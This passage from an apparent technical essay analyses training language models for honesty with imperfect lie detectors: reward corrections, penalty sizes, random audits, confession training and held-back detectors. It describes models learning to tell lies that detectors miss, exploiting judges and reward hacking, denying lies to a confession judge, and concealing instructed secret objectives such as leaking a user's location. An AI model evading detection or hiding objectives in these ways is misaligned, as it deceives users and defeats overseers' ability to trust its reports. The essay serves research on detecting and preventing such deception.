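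Training still hardly discourages lies that the detector rarely catches. With a 1% false alarm rate, a lie caught 5% of the time gets an average weight of −0.04, compared with −0.79 for a lie caught 80% of the time.

### Errors that follow the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on a harder kind of error. They replaced the answer key for mathematics problems with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the original dataset turned out to be right, so they removed those before training the same model on data in which half the answers were wrong.

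Even with the true error rates, the forward correction did about as well as ordinary GRPO. It and four other modified algorithms ended 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points below a model trained on correct answers. The correction assumes that errors occur at random, but in this experiment the checker always rejected the right answer to a mislabelled problem and always accepted one particular wrong answer. No single pair of weights can reverse the checker's verdicts on half the problems while keeping them on the rest. The model also already tended to give the accepted wrong answers. In a separate run with only wrong answers in the key, it earned about two and a half times as much reward as with correct ones.

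Zhu and Kang found similar results with errors that people had made. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found mistakes in 372. Models trained on the original examples with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected examples. For one model, the forward correction did significantly worse than ordinary GRPO.

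These are wrong answers rather than lies, and the mistakes came from the answer key rather than from a detector that misses certain kinds of lies. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of either correction against errors that the model can learn to trigger.

### Making the penalty larger

When a missed lie earns more than the truth, the developer can compensate by making caught lies cost more. Suppose a missed lie earns *b* more than the truth and a caught lie earns *L* less. Lying earns less on average when *eL* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*, so the penalty has to satisfy

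$$L > b\,\frac{1-e}{e} = b\left(\frac{1}{e}-1\right)$$

The factor 1/*e* − 1 is the average number of missed lies for every caught one. The penalty for each caught lie has to offset the extra reward earned by that many missed lies. In SOLiD, the gain is 1 and the penalty is 2, so the penalty is large enough if the detection rate is above one third, the break-even rate found earlier.

Economists use the same reasoning about lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the person who caused the harm had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should be the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. If that probability is one in four, the total is four times the harm and the punitive part is three times the harm, again 1/*e* − 1. The aim differs slightly from that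 of honesty training, because the rule is meant to make people pay for all the harm they cause, and a larger award could make them too cautious. A developer who wants no lies at all can treat the formula as a minimum, provided that honest responses are never penalized.

If honest responses sometimes do, a larger penalty also makes the truth less rewarding. With a false alarm rate of *f*, the truth loses *fL* on average. Lying earns less than the truth only when

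$$(1-e)\,b - eL < -fL, \quad\text{or}\quad L > b\,\frac{1-e}{e-f}$$

The second form holds when *e* is greater than *f*. If it isn't, the detector flags the truth at least as often as the lie, and a larger penalty does nothing to make the truth more attractive. No penalty works in that case. For a missed lie that earns one point more than the truth, the penalty has to be greater than:

| Detection rate | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
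|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 19 | 24 | none works |
| 1% | 99 | none works | none works |

Even when large penalties deter lying, they also fall on honest statements that the detector wrongly flags. At a 5% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, honest statements lose about 0.24 points on average, so the model might learn to avoid subjects on which honest answers often set off the detector. Having a trusted labeller review every flag before the developer applies the penalty prevents most of this loss.

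The SOLiD experiments partly test this rule on lying. At a 57% detection rate, the formula requires a penalty of 0.75. SOLiD's penalty was 2, yet the GRPO policy lied in 93% of its responses, probably because it learned to tell lies that were harder to catch than average. Deterring a lie with a 5% chance of detection would require a penalty of more than 19, which means giving a caught lie a reward below −18 instead of −1.

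### Training methods that weaken large penalties

Even a penalty of that size would have little effect on a reward model trained on preference labels. Caught lies already lose 88% of their comparisons with the truth, and a larger penalty could raise that only to 100%. Lies would then still win most comparisons at detection rates below 32%, only slightly better than the 38% threshold under SOLiD's actual penalty. Lies with a 5% chance of detection would win 69% of their comparisons even then. A developer who wants to use large penalties therefore has to train the reward model on the rewards themselves, as Cundy and Gleave did for their stronger version.

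GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a similar limit if the detector's verdicts set the rewards directly. Suppose a group contains one lie and seven truthful responses, none of which sets off a false alarm. After normalisation, the lie scores +2.65 if the detector misses it and −2.65 if the detector catches it, whatever the values of *b* and *L*. Lying therefore gets a positive score on average at any detection rate below 50%, however large the penalty. Dr. GRPO avoids this because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

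### Lies with no chance of detection

Every correction works only if each lie has some chance of being detected. If the process never catches a certain kind of lie, the weighted loss has no detected examples of it to weight and treats every response of that kind as honest. Under the backward correction with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, a lie that always passes gets a reward of 1.013, slightly more than the average of 1 for truthful responses. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it is never applied to lies that go undetected.

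Lies that the detector never catches may be common, since a 5% detection probability may mean that a fixed detector always catches 5% of lies and always misses the rest. Weighting each detected lie by 20 gives the right total for the original mix of lies. But if the model then learns to tell only the lies that the detector misses, there will be no detected lies to weight.

Random checks can provide a minimum chance of detection. If a trusted labeller who recognises the lies checks a random 1% of the responses that passed, every lie has at least a 1% chance of being caught. The penalty then has to be more than 99 times the gain from a missed lie.

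### Extreme weights and changing detection rates

Small detection probabilities also make the corrections unstable. Suppose a model tells 600 lies, each with a 1% chance of detection. The process will catch about six, and each will stand for 100. By chance alone, it could easily catch as few as 2 or as many as 11, which would imply anywhere from 200 to 1,100 lies. One honest response that the labeller mistakes for a lie adds another 100. Capping the weights at 20 would make the estimate steadier, but six caught lies would then imply only 120. (The error bound that Bekker and colleagues give for their weighted loss doesn't grow as *e* shrinks, but the proof seems to use the range of the costs before weighting.)

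Reward corrections for rarely caught lies are just as sensitive to errors in the assumed detection rate. With the values worked out above for hard-to-check statements, a lie earns an average reward of 0 if the detector catches it 5% of the time, as the developer assumed. If the true rate is 2%, the average reward is 0.75.

Corrections based on an overall rate can also become outdated during training. In the earlier example with checkable and hard-to-check lies, the average detection rate falls from 77% to 24% and then 7%, so the penalty needed to make the average lie unprofitable rises from 0.3 times the gain from a missed lie to 3.2 times and then 13 times. Using a separate rate for each kind of lie would handle a shift between kinds, but not a shift towards the lies that are hardest to check within each kind.

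The developer can keep estimating the rates during training, as Cai and colleagues do for the rate at which right answers are rejected. For a lie detector, however, their method of rechecking rejected answers would update only the false alarm rate. The developer would need a new random audit to update the detection rate.

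## Choosing which responses to check and what to reward

Correcting for missed lies requires knowing the detection rates, which are hard to measure and change during training. A developer can rely less on these rates by changing which responses the trusted labeller reads, or by changing the rewards so that the model gets less reward for a missed lie.

### Routing compared with random checks

SOLiD routes every flagged response to the trusted labeller. A simpler plan would spend the same number of trusted labels on responses chosen at random. Cundy and Gleave compare the two in an appendix. If there are *N* responses, a share α of them are lies, and the detector needs *n* lies to learn from, routing uses

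$$m = \frac{n}{\alpha} + N\big[e\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)\big]$$

trusted labels. The first term is the number of responses the labeller has to read to find *n* lies. The second counts the caught lies and false alarms that the labeller then reviews.

Under routing, the average lie earns 2 − 3*e*, however common lies are. Under random checking, the chance of catching a lie is simply *m*/*N*, the share of responses that the labeller reads, so a lie earns 2 − 3*m*/*N*. The table applies this to 120,000 responses and a detector that catches 80% of lies:

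| Share of responses that are lies | Lies used to train the detector | False alarm rate | Trusted labels | Average lie reward, random checks | Average lie reward, routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1% | 54,600 | 0.64 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1% | 40,680 | 0.98 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 18,000 | 1.55 | −0.4 |

(Cundy and Gleave print −0.29, 0.24 and 1.475 for random checks, but their formula gives the values in the table.)

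A truthful response earns a reward of 1, so random checks discourage lying in the first row and encourage it in the third, as Cundy and Gleave conclude. In the second row, the rewards for lying and telling the truth are much closer than their printed figure suggests. If the developer turned those rewards into SOLiD's preference labels, the labels would favor lies in 52% of comparisons with the truth, so random checks would fail to discourage lying there too.

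Random checks have to cover a third of all responses to remove the incentive to lie, even if lies are rare. Routing needs fewer labels as lies get rarer, except for those used to train the detector. In the second row, 30,000 of the 40,680 labels are used to find enough lies to train it. Cundy and Gleave therefore suggest that a developer might choose a worse detector that needs fewer examples. The detector in the third row raises five times as many false alarms but cuts the total number of labels by more than half.

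The labeller finds lies by reading randomly chosen responses, so the developer can keep some of those lies out of the detector's training data and use them to test the detector. The share it catches is a fair estimate for the model that wrote the responses, but not for the model after training.

### The lies that routing never checks

Routing's average of −0.4 hides the same problem as before. In the earlier example, the detector caught 95% of checkable lies and 5% of hard-to-check ones. Under SOLiD's rewards, different ways of checking would give:

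| Method | Checkable lies | Hard-to-check lies |
|---|---|---|
| Routing only | −0.85 | 1.85 |
| Random checks of 15% of responses | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Routing, plus 15% of passed responses | −0.87 | 1.42 |
| Routing, plus 30% of passed responses | −0.90 | 1.00 |

Random checks do much worse than detector-chosen checks on checkable lies but better on hard-to-check ones. A fixed detector misses the same lies every time, so the trusted labeller never sees them, even with more data or longer training. A random check can catch any of them if the labeller recognises the lie.

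To remove the incentive for hard-to-check lies, the developer must check about 30% of passed responses, which is almost as much work as random checking alone. A small audit is still useful because it can show the developer which kinds of responses to check. Suppose the audit shows that most missed lies are claims to have run some code, and that such claims appear in a tenth of responses. With 120,000 responses in total, checking 30% of that tenth would take only 3,600 labels.

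Cundy and Gleave also mention retraining the detector as new labels arrive, but leave this for later work. If all the new labels came from flagged responses, they would include no examples of the lies that the old detector missed. A developer who plans to update the detector therefore needs to check some responses at random, even if these checks are too few to deter lying.

### When targeted labels prevented collapse

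*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted and random labels in mathematics. The models answered each problem several times, and by default the training treated the most common answer as correct. When that answer was wrong, training rewarded the mistake and made it more common. The researchers limited themselves to the true answers for 20% of the problems.

Wang and colleagues looked for the problems on which a true answer would change training most. They calculated the relative scores that GRPO gives a problem's answers, first with the common answer as the answer key and then with the true answer, and measured the distance between the two sets of scores. If the common answer is right, the distance is zero. If it is wrong and all the other answers are right, the true answer reverses every score and the distance is at its maximum. If none of the answers is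 right, the distance is half the maximum, because the true answer removes a bad training signal without supplying a good one.

Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues used it only as a benchmark. Their practical method, CARE, trains one classifier to predict whether the common answer is right and another to predict the distance when it is wrong. It buys true answers for the doubtful problems with the largest predicted distances, and drops the other doubtful problems from training. Average scores on six mathematics tests were:

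| True answers used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the largest actual distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels hardly helped, and accuracy still collapsed during training. Choosing by actual distance largely prevented the collapse but didn't raise the smallest model's score. CARE did best, but comparing it with random labels exaggerates the benefit of targeting, because CARE, unlike the random method, also discards doubtful problems.

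The equivalent for honesty training would be to check the responses whose default labels do the most damage, such as lies that the default labeller rates far above the truth. These may not be the responses that look most like lies, and they may be harder to predict than mathematical errors. CARE's classifiers use the model's activations, the lengths of its answers and how much the answers disagree, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer or told the same lie might look reliable. CARE also collects labels only for problems that its first classifier flags as doubtful, so it can miss errors that the classifier doesn't flag, much as a lie detector can miss lies.

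### Rejecting flagged responses without review

SOLiD-Defer gives every flagged response a reward of −1, so the developer doesn't have to review them. In the first row of the routing table, it would need 6,000 trusted labels instead of 54,600. It saves fewer labels when lies are rare, as in the second row, where the developer would still need 30,000 of the 40,680 labels to train the detector. The detector in the third row would need only 3,000 labels, but 36% of the responses it flagged would be honest, and SOLiD-Defer would punish all of them.

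In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, Defer produced mostly honest models at detection rates of 80 to 90%, much as SOLiD did. But lying increased again at detection rates above 90%, where SOLiD works best. They suspect that false alarms caused this. Their detector could catch more than 99% of lies only with a false alarm rate above 10%. At those rates, about 5,850 of the 58,500 truthful responses in the training data would receive a reward of −1, while only about 585 lies would go undetected.

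Each false alarm gives the reward model an example of something other than lying that sets off the detector, such as a turn of phrase, and the policy can learn to avoid it. Cundy and Gleave describe an extreme case in which the detector catches every lie but also often flags the truth. The best policy is then to tell the truth in ways that don't set off the detector. That policy would be honest, but if the detector missed some lies, the same wording might help more of them go undetected. The evidence for this is thin, since the clearest increase came from one policy, trained at a 95% detection rate.

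Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such increase. At detection rates of 90% or more, both methods ended with undetected lies in roughly 10 to 20% of responses, and results at lower rates were noisy. Defer did no worse even when a detector trained on the MASK benchmark flagged up to about half of the 8B model's truthful responses. The average rewards help explain this. If the detector flags half of truthful responses and 99% of lies, a truthful response gets an average reward of 0 and a lie gets −0.97, so the model is still rewarded more for telling the truth.

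Their measure counts undetected lies, so it wouldn't show whether a model had started to avoid awkward subjects or to phrase honest answers less clearly. They didn't test how training affected the models' wider abilities. It's therefore well established that Defer needs fewer labels, but unclear how much it reduces the models' usefulness.

Cundy and Gleave suggest a compromise in which the developer automatically labels only the responses with extremely high or low scores and has the trusted labeller review the rest. This would save less of the labeller's work but avoid many of the false alarms. It would still miss any lie that the detector confidently scores as honest. Neither study tested this approach.

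### Leaving unverified responses out

SOLiD has a break-even detection rate of one third only because a missed lie earns more than the truth. A developer can remove that bonus by training only on responses that the trusted labeller has read. Unread responses then produce no update. Giving them a reward of 0 would be different, because in a GRPO group where every other response earned −1, a response with a reward of 0 would be reinforced.

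If the labeller reads a random 5% of responses and the developer trains only on those, every kind of lie that the labeller recognises gets less reward than the truth, including lies that are hard to check. If the developer also included the unread responses with cheap labels, the labeller would have to read a random sample of more than a third of the data to achieve this.

If the labeller reads only flagged responses, lies that the detector misses get no direct penalty and no bonus. In the earlier example, hard-to-check lies made up 2% of the reference model's responses. If training removed every checkable lie and left the ratio of hard-to-check lies to truthful responses unchanged, that share would rise only to 2.2%. Under SOLiD's rewards and a weak KL penalty, hard-to-check lies could make up almost all responses. The 2.2% figure is somewhat optimistic, because a reward model might still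 score unfamiliar lies too highly.

Wang and colleagues' experiments support leaving out doubtful labels, at least in mathematics. Models trained only on the fifth of problems with true answers did better than models also trained on the other problems with default answers. This held whether the fifth was chosen at random or by any of three other methods, including actual distance. The exception was CARE, which keeps only the default answers that its classifier rates as reliable and did worse without them. In a separate test, removing only the wrong default answers was enough to keep training stable.

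The main drawback is lost data. A small checked sample gives a noisier signal, and the developer loses the cheap labellers' judgments of which honest answers are most useful. The developer could keep some of that information by asking cheap labellers to compare only responses that the trusted labeller has already confirmed as honest.

### Rewarding confessions separately

Another approach is to train the model to report its own faults. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After its main answer, the model is asked for a confession, a full account of how well the answer complied with its instructions and policies. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the main answer's reward.

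Without this separation, a model that admitted to an undetected lie would lose three points under SOLiD's rewards if the developer then treated the lie as caught. With separate rewards, admitting the lie loses it nothing. The developer has to keep the rewards separate, because penalising answers based on the model's confessions would give it a reason to stop confessing.

Joglekar and colleagues tested the trained model for invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking, in situations unlike those used in training. When the model lied in its main answer or left out its faults, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, and much of the effect seems to come from asking for a confession.

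A judge still has to decide whether a confession is honest, and it can make mistakes. If the judge accepts true admissions and catches at least some false denials, honesty gets more reward on average. A denial that the judge never catches gets the same reward as an admission. This resembles pass-as-honest labelling and is safer than SOLiD, where missed lies get a bonus. Joglekar and colleagues assume that admitting misbehaviour is then the "path of least resistance". They report some support for this, especially when the misbehaviour is egregious.

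The bias can return in full if the judge also missed the original lie. Suppose a model falsely claims to have run some tests, and the judge has no record of what it did. When the model is later asked whether the claim was true, a denial of the lie looks correct to the judge, and an admission looks like a mistake. If the judge accepted 90% of such denials but only 60% of the admissions, denying the lie would earn more reward on average, and confession training would teach the model to cover its first lie with a second.

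However, an admission can make the judge's work easier, because confirming a specific fault is often simpler than finding one. If a model confesses that it skipped a test run, for example, the judge knows what to look for. Confessions are therefore most promising when the developer keeps records that can confirm them.

Even a perfectly honest confession doesn't make the main answer honest, but the developer can use the confession to warn the user, monitor the model or choose a different answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises another possible problem: training a model to confess changes the same weights it uses for ordinary work, which could make it worse at its tasks. The paper proposes putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights instead, and switching them off while the model writes its main answer.

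### Training on pre-written examples

A developer can avoid missed lies in the training data by writing the lies, because it then knows which answers are wrong and needs no detector. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) did this with 385 school-level questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. The researchers turned each question into two short conversations, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it gives the wrong answer. In both, the user then asks whether the response was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to imitate all 770 conversations.

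The researchers tested the model on four much longer tasks in which its instructions included a secret objective and an order to conceal it. One objective was to book flights only on a particular airline, even at much higher prices, and another was to share a user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. When asked afterwards about hidden objectives, the original GPT-4.1 denied having one every time. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and when there was no secret objective, it falsely confessed to one at most 1% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

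These results are impressive for 770 examples, but the model admitted less when the interview started with open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, or when the questions concerned harm. The training made the model more willing to admit its secret objectives, but it still carried them out as often as before.

The secret objectives were also written in the model's instructions, and the model reported them whether or not it had achieved them. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would admit to an objective it had acquired during training, or to a lie nobody had asked it to tell. With pre-written examples, the developer knows every label, but honesty about these invented errors may not extend to natural lies.

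The wrong answers also have a cost. Li and colleagues trained the model to write them as well as to admit them, which deliberately lowered its accuracy. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. They asked it each question ten times and built two training sets from the same questions. One used wrong answers that the model had given, and the other used wrong answers that it had never chosen. They call the first set on-policy and the second off-policy, although in both cases the model learned by imitating fixed examples. The results were:

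| | The model's own mistakes | Answers it never gave |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 11% | 48% |
| Extra confessions after wrong answers, when told to conceal them | 5 points | 48 points |
| Admitting hidden objectives | Much less often | Nearly always |

The second row is the confession rate after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones, so a model that confessed equally often after both would score zero. The original GPT-4.1 got 9% of the factual questions wrong, so training on its own mistakes did little damage but also taught little honesty that carried over to new situations. Chaurasia and colleagues consider this a negative result and think the version with foreign answers is suitable only for auditing, not for a model that people will use.

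One possible explanation is that the two sets teach different things. A model may believe its own mistakes, while an answer it never gives is more likely to contradict the information it has. If so, only the answers it never gives would provide practice in admitting a lie. Chaurasia and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing mistakes the model made often with mistakes it made rarely. This made almost no difference to how well honesty transferred, which counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because even the rare mistakes were answers the model sometimes gave. All the results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from a single training run of each kind.

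### Keeping some detectors out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional detectors out of labelling and using them to check whether a model has adapted to the ones used for labelling. The drawback is that fewer lies are caught during training. Suppose a developer has two detectors that each catch 80% of lies and make unrelated errors. Labelling with both would catch 96% of lies. Labelling with only one would catch 80%, but the developer could then use the other to check whether the trained model was still lying.

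*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a search for a French speaker to show the value of holding a test back from training. If you ask passers-by to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster offering a million pounds to anyone who can say a certain sentence in French, people who don't speak it will look up the translation, so success is very weak evidence that someone speaks French. The post also addresses the objection that real detectors may be too weak for holding them back to help. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test, then a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. Holding back a weak test is still better than making it useless by training against it, but passing a weak test isn't enough to rely on.

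Developers can make a held-back detector less reliable without training on it. If they keep changing the training method until a model passes, they may select one that passes by luck. If 20 ineffective methods each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that what a developer leaves out of training determines how well they can measure alignment later. A developer might therefore keep one detector for regular use and save another, or a random audit, for the final decision.

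A held-back detector may also miss the same lies as the one used in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained with reasoning models as judges also learned to fool the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard. They also summarise a study in which an auditing agent with no information about the judge identified all six training runs where the model had learned to exploit the judge. The first study suggests that another detector of the same type may give false reassurance, but the auditing result makes it more plausible that a different kind of check can work.

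Even the original detector's scores contain more information than its flags. Many of the undetected lies from Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive policy still scored well above typical truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. A developer who compared the full range of scores before and after training might notice a shift in the scores even as the number of flags fell.

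### Using detections to find causes

A developer who catches a model lying can try to find out why it lied and change whatever made lying likely, instead of penalizing the lie. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that detecting misalignment lets researchers study ways to prevent or remove it, and that this works better when the detector is more robust.

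For example, Cundy and Gleave read the lies that the original Llama 8B model told and found that they were typically innocuous or came from prompts saying that outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie. A developer who found such prompts in ordinary training data could remove or rewrite them. If the lies the detector missed had the same cause as the ones it caught, this would prevent both.

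Gupta and Joshi's survey gives stronger evidence from programming and other tasks with automatic checks. One audit used 16 responses per task to predict where software tests would accept wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected wrong acceptances. In another study, tightening the automatic graders for AI agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success at the tasks. In a third, models learned to cheat from example solutions even though only 1.2% of them contained cheating. Keeping only the examples that truly solved the task removed the behaviour.

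These studies concern cheating rather than lying, but some lies probably have similar causes. If a model claims to have finished tasks that it had no tools to complete, the developer can supply the tools or stop rewarding apparent success on impossible tasks. Finding and fixing the cause takes time and judgment, and the first explanation may be wrong. A fix based on caught lies may not prevent missed lies that have other causes, so the developer still needs a random audit or a held-back detector afterwards.
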